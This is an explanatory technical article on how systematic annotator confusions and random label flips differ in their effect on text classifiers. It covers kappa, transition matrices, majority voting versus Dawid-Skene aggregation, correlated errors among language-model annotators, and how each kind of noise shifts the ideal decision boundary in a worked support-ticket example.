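# Systematic annotator disagreement and random label errors: how each affects text classifiers

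## Label noise, annotators and the two kinds of error compared

Label noise is the difference between the labels in a dataset and the labels taken to be correct. It matters because a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, learns from labelled examples, and both people and language models make mistakes when they supply the labels. The share of labels that are wrong is the noise rate, written ε. Two datasets with the same noise rate can contain very different errors. Annotators who slip now and then scatter their wrong labels over all the other categories, while those who share a confusion repeatedly put the same wrong label on the same sort of example.

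### A classifier for support tickets

A software company might train a text classifier to assign each customer support message, or ticket, to one of three departments: billing, technical or account. In this example, it has 3,000 old tickets to train on, 1,000 for each department. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) studied a classifier of this kind called Laya. It reads a message and a list of named options, such as departments, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. They fine-tuned Laya, meaning they continued training the already trained model, on up to 2,818 labelled rows.

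For the ticket "You charged me after I closed my account", the classifier might output 0.55 for billing, 0.41 for account and 0.04 for technical. The company sends the ticket to the department with the highest probability. A small change in wording can put account ahead of billing. The decision boundary between two classes consists of the texts at which they tie for first place. The decision depends only on which side of the boundary a text falls, so the probability of billing can fall from 0.95 to 0.70 on an easy ticket without changing where it goes, while a much smaller shift on the ticket above sends it to the wrong department.

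Training raises the probability the model gives to whatever label each example has. If the ticket about the closed account is labeled "account", training raises the probability of "account" for that ticket and for similar ones. Billing and account are confusable classes. Their texts overlap, so people and models often mistake one for the other.

### Annotators and agreement

A careful company gives each ticket to two or three annotators who work independently, then combines their labels into one, most often by majority vote. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) did this with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Three paid workers labelled each image, and all three agreed on 60.27% of the images. When labels were taken from only one worker per image, about 18% were wrong.

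Language models now do much of this work. In Khan and Misri's Laya study, a model wrote messages to fit a chosen answer. In a second pass, the same model picked an answer given only the message and the options, and the pipeline kept a row only if this answer matched the chosen one. Khan and Misri point out that this screening cannot remove an error that both passes share, and that "correct" here means the answer the message was written to fit, since no human labelled anything. A noise rate is always relative to some such reference, which for the photographs is the official CIFAR-10 label.

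How well do two annotators agree? The obvious measure is the percentage of items on which they give the same label, and it can mislead badly. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives the example of an observer who answers "yes" for 20 subjects out of 100 and "no" for 80, next to a colleague who answers "no" every time. They agree on 80% of subjects, although the colleague has not looked at any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

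κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For each class, the share of items that one annotator puts in it is multiplied by the share that the other puts there, and pₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect. In Bland's example pₑ is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which equals p, so kappa is 0.

Kappa can be low on real text. For *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a benchmark of Arabic posts about anxiety, two native speakers labelled 1,000 posts and agreed on 51.1% of them. Kappa was 0.378, which implies that they would have agreed on about 21% by chance. This kappa is "fair" on one common scale, but Bland treats such scales as rough guides because kappa also depends on how common each class is.

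Kappa is a poor instrument for finding out where the errors go. Suppose that each of two annotators mislabels 20% of the company's tickets.

- If each annotator errs independently and spreads the errors evenly over the other two departments, they agree on 66% of tickets and kappa is 0.49.
- If each annotator independently labels 30% of billing tickets and 30% of technical tickets "account", and gets every account ticket right, they agree on 72% and kappa is 0.54.
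- If they both put "account" on exactly the same 600 tickets, kappa is 1.

The first two values are close enough that a small sample could easily reverse their order, and an annotation project with the last value would normally pass for perfect. More generally, Artstein and Poesio note in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that good agreement cannot guarantee valid labels, because two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

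### The transition matrix

The transition matrix T is a more informative description, but it needs the correct labels as well as the given ones. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an example of true class i carries label j, so each row adds up to 1. The diagonal entry T_ii is the probability that an example of class i is labelled correctly, and 1 − T_ii is the noise rate within that class.

Uniform random flips, also called symmetric noise, make every wrong label equally likely. With K classes, each wrong label gets probability ε/(K − 1), which is ε/2 for three departments:

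| True class | Labelled billing | Labelled technical | Labelled account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1 − ε | ε/2 | ε/2 |
| Technical | ε/2 | 1 − ε | ε/2 |
| Account | ε/2 | ε/2 | 1 − ε |

Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, who tested a widely used language encoder on noisy text data, connect injected noise of this general sort with crowd workers who answer at random. The alternative they inject is "single-flip" noise, in which every wrong label of a given class is the same other class. That is fixed-mapping noise. In its one-to-one form each class has a partner of its own, for instance the next class in the list:

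| True class | Labelled billing | Labelled technical | Labelled account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1 − ε | ε | 0 |
| Technical | 0 | 1 − ε | ε |
| Account | ε | 0 | 1 − ε |

Going around a list is convenient for experiments and not very lifelike. Khan and Misri instead chose as each option's partner the wrong option to which their cleanly trained models gave the most probability. Nothing in that rule stops two options from having the same partner, and then the mapping is many-to-one. In the company's case, annotators might fall back on "account" whenever they are unsure, since everybody who writes in has an account:

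| True class | Labelled billing | Labelled technical | Labelled account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1 − ε | 0 | ε |
| Technical | 0 | 1 − ε | ε |
| Account | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Billing and technical are the source classes here, and account is the receiving class. Something similar seems to have happened with the Arabic posts, where the three largest cells of disagreement all involve a catch-all category. This evidence is only suggestive, because a table comparing two annotators doesn't include the true labels and so can't show which annotator was wrong.

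Label noise can fall anywhere between a fixed mapping and uniform flips. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) define the "spread" of the noise as the number of wrong classes that a label can move to. A fixed mapping has a spread of 1, and uniform flips among K classes have a spread of K − 1. Wei and colleagues found that their human labels looked like a mixture of the two. Annotators often mislabeled most classes as one or a few similar classes, and rarely as the others, with those rarer errors spread roughly evenly. They mistook trucks and automobiles for each other in roughly 25–30% of cases.

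The name of a type of label noise can be misleading. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares symmetric noise with "confusion-calibrated" noise, in which the chance of each wrong label is proportional to the exponential of an entry in a trained model's confusion matrix. If those entries are proportions between 0 and 1, no wrong class can be more than about 2.7 times as likely as another, so the noise is much closer to uniform flips than to a fixed mapping. If they are raw counts, the exponential exaggerates every difference and the noise can come close to a fixed mapping.

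### Two meanings of "fixed"

A fixed mapping can be partial or total. In a partial mapping, the wrong label is always the same, but the examples that receive it are selected at random. At ε = 0.3, about 300 of the 1,000 billing tickets are labeled "account" and the rest are labeled correctly. In a total mapping, ε = 1 and all 1,000 are labeled "account".

A one-to-one mapping applied to every ticket only renames the departments. A classifier trained on those labels would send every ticket to the wrong department, but swapping the names back would fix this completely. A many-to-one mapping applied to every ticket, however, destroys information. If all billing and technical tickets are labelled "account", the dataset contains only one label, and renaming it can't recover the three departments.

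Most research concerns partial mappings. Zhu and colleagues note the usual assumption that the correct label remains the most probable one in each row of T, which for a fixed mapping means ε below 1/2. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, call noise class-preserving if each input's most probable label is the same after the noise as before it. This condition fails in their example of animal pictures, where annotators label wolves as dogs more often than as wolves. From here on, fixed-mapping noise means a partial mapping unless stated otherwise.

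In all these matrices, every ticket in a class has the same chance of being mislabeled. With input-dependent noise, the probability of a wrong label depends on the text as well as on its true class. "Please refund my last invoice" is hard to mislabel, while the complaint about a charge on a closed account could reasonably go to either of two desks. The entries T_ij become functions T_ij(x) of the text x, and a single table can then give only their averages over each class. Oyen and colleagues expect errors to be concentrated on ambiguous inputs, such as blurred images or patients whose test results contradict each other, and Wei and colleagues found that human errors do depend on the image.

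### Matching the noise rates

A fair comparison between scattered and directed errors needs the same number of wrong labels on both sides. This is easy to get wrong, because ε in a transition matrix is a rate within a class, and a many-to-one mapping leaves the receiving class untouched. The overall noise rate is the average of the within-class rates, weighted by the size of each class:

overall ε = Σᵢ πᵢ (1 − T_ii)

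where πᵢ is the share of examples whose true class is i. For three equal classes, two of which lose 30% of their labels to the third, this gives (0.3 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.2. The right opponent is therefore uniform noise at 20%. Somebody who set both dials to 30% would be comparing 600 wrong labels with 900, and might credit the mapping with a mildness that came from the smaller number of errors. Class sizes matter too. If account made up 60% of all tickets and the other two departments 20% each, the same mapping would produce an overall rate of only 12%.

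With the rates matched, the 3,000 tickets look like this on average:

| Label in the dataset | Uniform flips, 20% in each class | One-to-one mapping, 20% in each class | Many-to-one mapping, 30% in two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 1,000, of which 200 wrong | 1,000, of which 200 wrong | 700, none wrong |
| Technical | 1,000, of which 200 wrong | 1,000, of which 200 wrong | 700, none wrong |
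| Account | 1,000, of which 200 wrong | 1,000, of which 200 wrong | 1,600, of which 600 wrong |

Every column contains 600 wrong labels. The many-to-one mapping also changes the apparent class sizes and concentrates the errors, so that 37.5% of the tickets labelled "account" belong to other classes.

Even uniform noise has two versions. The replacement label may come from all K classes or only from the K − 1 wrong ones (*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, 2026). A draw from all K sometimes returns the correct label, so a stated noise level of ε gives a real error rate of ε(K − 1)/K. *An Effective Label Noise Model for DNN Text Classification* (Jindal, Pressel and colleagues, 2019) describes its noise level as the overall probability of a label error, but its formula for uniform flips draws from all K classes. Read literally, that formula would turn a stated 30% into 20% with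 three classes and 27% with ten. So "30% noise" on the company's tickets could mean 900 wrong labels or 600, depending on the formula used.

Khan and Misri matched their noise rates properly. At a nominal 20%, uniform flips and partner noise each changed 548 of the 2,818 rows. They acknowledge that the runs still differ in two ways. Partner noise concentrates a class's wrong labels on one option, and the model already tends to confuse that option with the right one. A randomly chosen partner would have separated the two effects, but they did not run that experiment. Both effects bear on whether it matters where the wrong labels go when noise rates are equal.

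## How combining annotators' votes produces a fixed mapping

The usual remedy for label errors is a majority vote, which tends to work when the wrong votes are scattered over several labels. But when most annotators share a confusion, each added vote makes the wrong label more likely to win, and with enough votes the majority vote can map the whole class to that label.

### A confusion matrix for each annotator

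Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their model has a separate transition matrix for each annotator j, called a confusion matrix, whose entry θ⁽ʲ⁾ₖₗ means the same as T_kl but for annotator j alone. The model also includes each class's prevalence πₖ, which is its share of the items.

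To generate data, the model draws an item's true class according to the prevalences, and each annotator then draws a label from the row of their own matrix for that class. Once the class is fixed, one annotator's draw has no bearing on another's:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | class k) = θ⁽¹⁾ₖ,y₁ × … × θ⁽ⁿ⁾ₖ,yₙ

This is the assumption that votes are independent given the class. Under it, two annotators may both tend to label billing tickets "account", but they mislabel the same billing tickets no more often than expected by chance.

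### The arithmetic of the vote

Suppose that all annotators have the same matrix and that a billing ticket can only attract two labels, "billing" and "account". Each annotator errs with probability p. For an odd number n of annotators, the majority is wrong when more than half of them err, so the transition matrix of the voted labels has the entry

T(billing → account) = Σ C(n, m) pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summed over m from (n + 1)/2 to n

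where C(n, m) counts the ways of choosing which m annotators err. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, prove the same formula for two classes. With p = 0.4 and five annotators, the terms for three, four and five errors are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which makes 32%. If p is 0.6 instead, the same sum gives the probability that the majority is right, so it is wrong 68% of the time.

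With three departments, wrong votes can also split between two labels. The table compares split and directed errors, with ties settled by a coin toss.

| One annotator's errors on billing tickets | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, half to each wrong department | 40% wrong | 23% | 2% | 0% |
| 40%, all to "account" | 40% wrong | 32% | 15% | 0% |
| 60%, half to each wrong department | 60% wrong | 55% | 41% | 0% |
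| 60%, all to "account" | 60% wrong | 68% | 85% | 100% |

As the number of votes grows, the winning label for each true class becomes the one with the highest probability in that class's row of the matrix. Under uniform flips, the correct label wins until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 67% for three classes and 90% for ten. Under a fixed mapping, it wins only while the error rate is below 50%. With enough votes, annotators who are wrong 60% of the time can therefore produce perfect labels if their errors are uniform, or entirely wrong ones if their errors follow a fixed mapping.

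When the most common label for a class is wrong, adding annotators moves the majority vote closer to giving every item in that class the wrong label. If annotators label 60% of both billing and technical tickets "account", the majority vote of a large enough panel would label all 3,000 tickets "account". With only five votes per ticket, the overall noise rate already rises from 40% to about 46%.

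Real annotators differ, so the number who share a habit can matter more than the average error rate. Suppose that two of five annotators always label billing tickets "account" and the other three always label them correctly. The average error rate on these tickets is 40%, but the majority vote is always right. If a third annotator also labels them "account", the average rises to 60% and the five votes map every billing ticket to "account". Majority voting cannot detect this because, as Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2024) point out in *Annot-Mix*, it treats all annotators as equally accurate.

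### What confusion matrices can undo

Dawid and Skene's model can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through an example with two categories whose prevalences are 0.2 and 0.8. Two annotators choose category 1 and one chooses category 2. The two who chose category 1 are not very reliable, since they give that label to 40% and 30% of the items that belong to category 2. Multiplying each category's prevalence by the probabilities of the three votes given that category yields 0.00975 for category 1 and 0.0768 for category 2. After normalization, the majority's choice has a probability of only 0.11.

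The same calculation works well on the company's tickets. Suppose five annotators each label 60% of billing and technical tickets "account" and get every account ticket right. No account or technical ticket is labeled "billing", so a single "billing" vote identifies a billing ticket, even against four "account" votes. The same is true of "technical" votes. Only tickets with five "account" votes remain in doubt, and a billing or technical ticket gets all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Majority voting leaves about 1,365 wrong labels among the 3,000 tickets, whereas using the confusion matrices leaves about 156.

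That calculation assumes that the company knows the matrices. In practice it has to estimate them from the votes. Dawid and Skene did this with the EM algorithm, which starts with estimates of the true labels, computes each annotator's matrix from them, recomputes the labels from the matrices, and repeats. But an error that annotators share can produce the same votes as a different true class. In *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion*, Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) estimate the matrices while training a classifier. They show that infinitely many pairs of classifier and annotator matrices fit the same labels, and they choose the pair with the least accurate annotators. They prove that this recovers the true matrices if annotators, on average, give each label to items of its own class at a higher rate than to items of any other class.

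The many-to-one mapping passes this test because all account tickets get the label "account", compared with 60% of billing and technical tickets. A one-to-one mapping at 60% fails it, because 60% of billing tickets get the label "technical" but only 40% of technical tickets do. So a shared confusion can be strong enough to make the majority vote wrong and still be recoverable in principle, as long as the votes are independent given the class.

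### Errors on the same texts

Annotators' errors often aren't independent, because some tickets are hard for everybody. Suppose all five annotators mislabel the same 600 billing tickets and the same 600 technical tickets, and get everything else right. Each annotator's confusion matrix is the same as before, but every ticket now has five identical votes.

| Wrong labels among 3,000 tickets | Errors fall independently | Errors fall on the same tickets |
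|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | about 1,365 | 1,200 |
| Dawid–Skene with the correct matrices | about 156 | 1,200 |

The model loses its advantage and is also overconfident. It gives "account" a probability of 87% for each of the 2,200 tickets with five "account" votes, but only 1,000 of them are account tickets. Majority voting does slightly better than under independence, because the 800 easy tickets no longer get a wrong majority by chance. At a 40% error rate, however, dependence makes majority voting worse. 40% of billing tickets stay mislabeled no matter how many people vote, whereas 25 independent annotators would bring the rate down to 15%.

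Most cases lie between these extremes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study voters who choose between two labels and err when a hidden score crosses a threshold. In their model, the scores of any two voters have correlation ρ. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ), where e is each voter's error rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For e = 0.4 and a modest correlation of 0.25, the limit is 31%, only slightly below the 32% error rate of a majority of five independent voters.

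When annotators share a confusion and vote independently, the combined vote eventually mislabels the whole class as annotators are added. If their votes are dependent, it mislabels only the texts that most annotators get wrong. The result looks like an ordinary partial mapping in a transition matrix, even though the noise depends on the input.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides an annotator's error into parts that come from the item, the annotator's lasting habits, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Collecting more votes averages out the effects of passing circumstances and of habits that differ from person to person, but not the error that comes from the item, because all annotators read the same text.

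### Why several classes lose labels to the same one

One reason wrong labels can gather in one class is that annotators who are unsure about a text choose a default label, such as "account", "neutral" or "none". Every class with difficult texts then loses some of them to the default. In an invented example from Chew and colleagues, annotators judge the false claim that a recent study proves that coffee cures depression, and the mistaken answer is "Unverifiable". Passonneau and Carpenter report a real case from a corpus in which annotators marked names. The annotators tended to miss the same hard names, and a missed name of any kind counts as ordinary text. The catch-all category in the Arabic anxiety posts may have worked in the same way.

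Annotators may also overuse a label because it is common. An annotator who has to guess will be right most often by choosing the most frequent class, so that class takes labels from rarer ones. When Passonneau and Carpenter had crowd workers choose among the dictionary senses of words, the estimated matrices mostly showed a fairly small bias towards the frequent senses. This supports the direction of the effect, but the bias is far below the 50% error rate at which voting starts to add errors.

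A badly written guideline can do more damage, since every annotator reads it. If the rule for "account" covers "any message that mentions the customer's account", careful annotators will give that label to half the billing tickets, and recruiting more of them won't help. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a way to look for such rules when a language model does the labelling. Reviewers use the confusion matrix to find classes that the model predicts too often, then read the individual documents alongside the guideline. They revise the guideline only if the same faulty clause explains most of the cases they reviewed. This requirement is sensible because the excess predictions could equally come from the model or from wrong reference labels.

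*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) includes a confusion table for a text task that shows wrong labels concentrating in one class, although the annotators are language models. Nine models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The reference label was the majority vote of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair.

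| Label from the human majority | Wrong label from the models | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Contradiction | 14 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 12 |
| Entailment | Neutral | 11 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 7 |
| Other combinations | | 7 |

Of the 51 errors, 26 were pairs wrongly labeled "contradiction", although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of all pairs. The errors tended toward this one label but did not follow a fixed mapping, since those on entailment pairs divided almost evenly between two labels. On 22 of the 51 pairs, the most common human label had less than half of the votes, so some of these "errors" are probably reasonable disagreement.

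### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A company might replace its five annotators with five language models from different developers, hoping for five independent opinions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make independent errors on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both had answered wrongly.

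Among 71 models answering questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random picks. Among 349 models on a set where most questions had nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies and architectures, so using better models may not make errors more independent.

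Random picking is a low baseline for how often wrong answers coincide, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would attract people too. Shared errors affect a vote the same way whatever their cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

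Exam questions are not annotation, which is why Kohli's sentence pairs matter more here. For every two models, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more models of this kind would not raise the number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72% of the pairs. Kohli then simulated votes from each model's confusion matrix, drawing them independently for pairs of similar difficulty, and the simulated majority was right on about 94%. This is close to a direct test of Dawid and Skene's assumption that annotators err independently given the true label, and the gap of about 22 percentage points shows that the assumption does not hold for this panel.

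Choosing models from different developers hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most strongly correlated pair. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact figures are dated.

Other studies found that voting among language models does help. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that a majority vote across models raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on average, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected statistic similar to kappa. Voting among the human coders raised agreement by 0.08. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, a vote of three models generally agreed with crowd workers better than single models did, but a vote of five did slightly worse than a vote of three.

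These results are more consistent than they seem, because the gain of 0.07 is relative to the average model, and Kohli's panel also beat its average member, by about 4.5 points. It beat its best member by only 0.2 points. Combining a few votes removes the mistakes peculiar to each model but not the mistakes they share.

Those common mistakes can favor one label. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers label each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. GPT-5.6 Terra and four models built for Arabic all used the label "sexist" too often, judged against the human majority. For instance, GPT-5.6 Terra applied it to religious advice about modest dress. Giving the model the annotators' own definition reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A vote among models that share a bias would probably preserve it. Smaller encoders trained on the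 human labels erred in the opposite direction and missed implicit sexism, so mixing different kinds of annotator may help more than adding models of one kind.

*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that language models with similar training data break the independence assumption, and cites a proof by Balasubramanian and colleagues that correlated errors can reverse which label is the most probable. For example, if three near-copies of one model vote "account" and two unrelated annotators of equal accuracy vote "billing", the effective count is closer to two to one for "billing", because the near-copies add little independent evidence to each other. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) therefore includes the dependence between judges in the model that combines their votes.

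Accounting for correlations between annotators can correct for votes that are effectively counted twice, but it can't recover a correct label that no annotator chose. On Kohli's sentence pairs, Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Weights that accounted for the correlations scored 72.4%, but on another dataset they did worse than the majority vote.

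### Keeping the votes separate

The company could also skip the vote and train on all five labels for each ticket. *To Aggregate or Not?* compares the two options using worst-case bounds on the classifier's error. Voting lowers the noise rate, but separate labels provide more training signal. Separate labels get the better bound when the drop in the noise rate is below a threshold that shrinks as the dataset grows. The paper concludes that separate labels are preferable when annotators are few or often wrong.

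The paper's experiments mostly agree, but one result is weak. With about 50 human labels per photograph and few errors, voting did clearly better than using separate labels. With three labels per photograph and about 18% errors, separate labels scored 89.77% and voting 89.52% under ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's own test (p = 0.71).

A shared confusion above 50% is a special case of that comparison. Voting then raises the noise rate, so the "drop" is negative and separate labels have the better bound at any dataset size, as long as the extra labels add some information. This advantage is limited because, with the 60% confusion, annotators still label billing tickets "account" more often than "billing", and a classifier that learns these proportions will still choose "account". Separate labels keep the 40% of votes that were right. A majority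 vote of 25 annotators would leave correct labels on only 15% of billing tickets and discard the split votes that can be used to estimate confusion matrices.

Some methods use those votes during training. Herde and colleagues train a classifier together with a model of each annotator, whose confusion matrix may vary with the input. Their method did better than eleven others across eleven datasets of images, text and tables, but it assumes that annotators label independently and initially sets each one's accuracy at 90%.

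On the Arabic comments, Bazaid and Zubiaga compared majority labels with "soft" labels, where two votes out of three for "sexist" become a training target of two thirds. The encoders' overall scores hardly changed. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on comments they had disagreed about, but moved predictions further from the votes where all three had agreed. If all the annotators make the same mistake on a text, its soft and majority labels are the same, so keeping the votes separate doesn't help.

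## How each kind of noise moves the ideal decision boundary

Even a perfect learner can make wrong decisions if its labels are wrong in a consistent direction. To isolate that effect, suppose the company has unlimited labelled tickets and a classifier that can learn any pattern in them. Suppose also that the noise is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the ticket's true department.

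### From true probabilities to noisy ones

Let pᵢ be the probability that a ticket with a given text truly belongs to department i. For "You charged me after I closed my account", suppose these probabilities are 0.55 for billing, 0.41 for account and 0.04 for technical. None of them is 0 or 1 because different customers could send the same words and need different departments. The best possible rule, called the Bayes classifier, picks the department with the largest pᵢ.

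The labels follow other probabilities. A ticket carries label j if it belongs to some class i and the noise turns i into j, which has probability pᵢT_ij. Adding up over all true classes gives the probability of label j:

q_j = Σᵢ T_ij pᵢ

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) writes this as q = Tᵀp. The formula assumes class-conditional noise by using the same T for every text.

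Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) show in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* that, with unlimited data, ordinary training makes the classifier output q instead of p. The classifier then picks the class with the largest q, so the noise does not harm a decision as long as that class also has the largest p.

### Uniform flips keep the order

Under uniform flips, a label is j either because the true class is j and the label survived, or because one of the other classes flipped to it:

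q_j = (1 − ε)p_j + (ε/(K − 1))(1 − p_j) = ε/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1))p_j

Each class's probability is multiplied by the same number, and then the same constant is added. The order of the classes stays the same if the multiplier is positive, which holds when ε is below (K − 1)/K. The same limit applies to a majority vote of many independent annotators.

At ε = 0.2 with three departments, the formula becomes q = 0.1 + 0.7p. The probabilities for the ticket about the closed account change from 0.55, 0.41 and 0.04 to 0.485, 0.387 and 0.128. Billing's lead over account shrinks from 0.14 to about 0.10, but billing is still the most probable department. At ε = 2/3, every department has a probability of one third for every text, so the labels give no information about the correct department. Beyond that point the order reverses, and the classifier picks the least probable department.

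Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove this for any number of classes. The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric, that ε is below (K − 1)/K, and that the classifier's estimates of the label probabilities converge to the real ones as the data grow. It does not require knowing ε. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) applies the same argument to a different training objective.

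An older result does not need a flexible classifier. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, look at the loss function, the penalty that training tries to minimise. They call a loss symmetric if its values for all K possible labels always add up to the same constant C, whatever the classifier outputs. For such a loss and uniform flips,

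expected loss on noisy labels = εC/(K − 1) + (1 − εK/(K − 1)) × expected loss on correct labels

Below (K − 1)/K, the classifier that minimises one side also minimises the other. This holds for any distribution of texts, even if the company can only choose among, say, linear classifiers. Counting errors is a symmetric loss because exactly K − 1 of the K labels count as wrong for any prediction. Mean absolute error is also symmetric, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks, is not. With three departments, its values for the three possible labels add up to about 3.3 if the classifier gives each department a probability of one third, and to about 9.2 if it outputs 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

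So with cross-entropy the guarantee depends on the classifier being flexible enough to reproduce q. This restriction matters because even mild symmetric noise can leave linear models little better than random guessing, according to earlier work cited in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016). *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) offers a general way to make a non-symmetric loss symmetric.

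*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calls it "immunity" when a learner can ignore the noise and still end up with the best classifier. Among class-conditional noises, only uniform flips leave the decision unchanged for all possible class probabilities p. When billing and account tie as the most probable labels for a text, they must still tie after the noise for the boundary to stay in place. This must hold whatever the probability of technical, so technical's errors must split evenly between the two. By the same argument for the other pairs, every department's errors must be spread evenly, and the ties then survive only if all departments have the same noise rate.

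### A mapping moves the boundary

Now suppose that annotators label a share ε of billing tickets "account" and make no other mistakes. Then

q_billing = (1 − ε)p_billing

q_account = p_account + εp_billing

The two tie when p_account = (1 − 2ε)p_billing. If technical is out of the question, the two true probabilities add up to 1, and the boundary lies at

p_billing = 1/(2(1 − ε))

| Billing tickets labelled "account" | Boundary, as the true probability of billing | How many times as probable as account billing must be |
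|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.625 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 0.714 | 2.5 |
| 40% | 0.833 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | no ratio is enough |

The closed-account ticket is only 1.34 times as likely to be billing as account, so the ideal classifier switches it to account once annotators mislabel about 13% of billing tickets as account. Under uniform label flips, the ticket would stay in billing at flip rates up to 67%.

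When half of billing tickets are mislabeled as account, even a ticket that certainly belongs to billing is equally likely to get either label. Any doubt makes account the more likely label, so billing disappears from the predictions. Human labels sometimes reach this point. On a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, Wei and colleagues found that the most common label for pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong.

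The general formula for two classes comes from Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. Let ρ₊ be the share of the first class labelled as the second, and ρ₋ the share of the second labelled as the first. If the two add up to less than 1, the best classifier for the noisy labels puts its boundary at

p = (1/2 − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Setting ρ₋ to 0 gives the boundary in the table. If the two rates are equal, the boundary stays at 0.5, while rates of 30% and 10% put it at 0.667. Errors between two classes therefore cancel to the extent that their rates are equal in both directions. Annotators mislabelled trucks as automobiles and automobiles as trucks, but Wei and colleagues note that they favoured "automobile", and likewise "horse" over "deer". The errors would then cancel only partly, leaving a smaller shift in the boundary.

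A one-to-one mapping around the list has a milder effect than a one-way mapping at the same within-class rate. If some billing tickets become "technical" while some technical tickets become "account", technical gains labels from billing but loses some of its own. The boundary between billing and technical then moves to (1 − ε)/(2 − 3ε), which is 0.571 at 20%, 0.636 at 30%, and still 1 at 50%.

When classes swap labels in pairs, the boundary within each pair stays in place, but the boundaries between pairs can move. Suppose A and B swap 40% of their labels, and so do C and D. Take a text with probabilities of 0.42 for A, 0 for B, and 0.29 each for C and D. The swap moves 40% of A's probability to B, which leaves A with 0.25. C and D exchange equal amounts and stay at 0.29, so each is now more probable than A, the correct class.

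### Several classes mapped to the same one

Suppose that annotators label 30% of both billing and technical tickets "account". At equal overall noise rates, the comparison is with uniform flips at 20%. Here is what each does to a ticket with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3:

| | Billing | Technical | Account | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Billing |
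| Uniform flips, 20% in each department | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | Billing |
| Billing and technical mapped to account, 30% in each | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.51 | Account |

Uniform flips at 20% are equivalent to picking 30% of all tickets at random and giving each a label drawn from the three departments with equal probability. A third of those labels happen to be right, which leaves 20% of all tickets mislabeled. The mapping is equivalent to picking 30% of all tickets at random and labeling every one "account". A third of those labels are also right, because a third of all tickets belong to account. In both cases, each department keeps 70% of its original probability. Uniform flips then add 0.1 to each department's probability, whereas the mapping adds 0.3 to account's.

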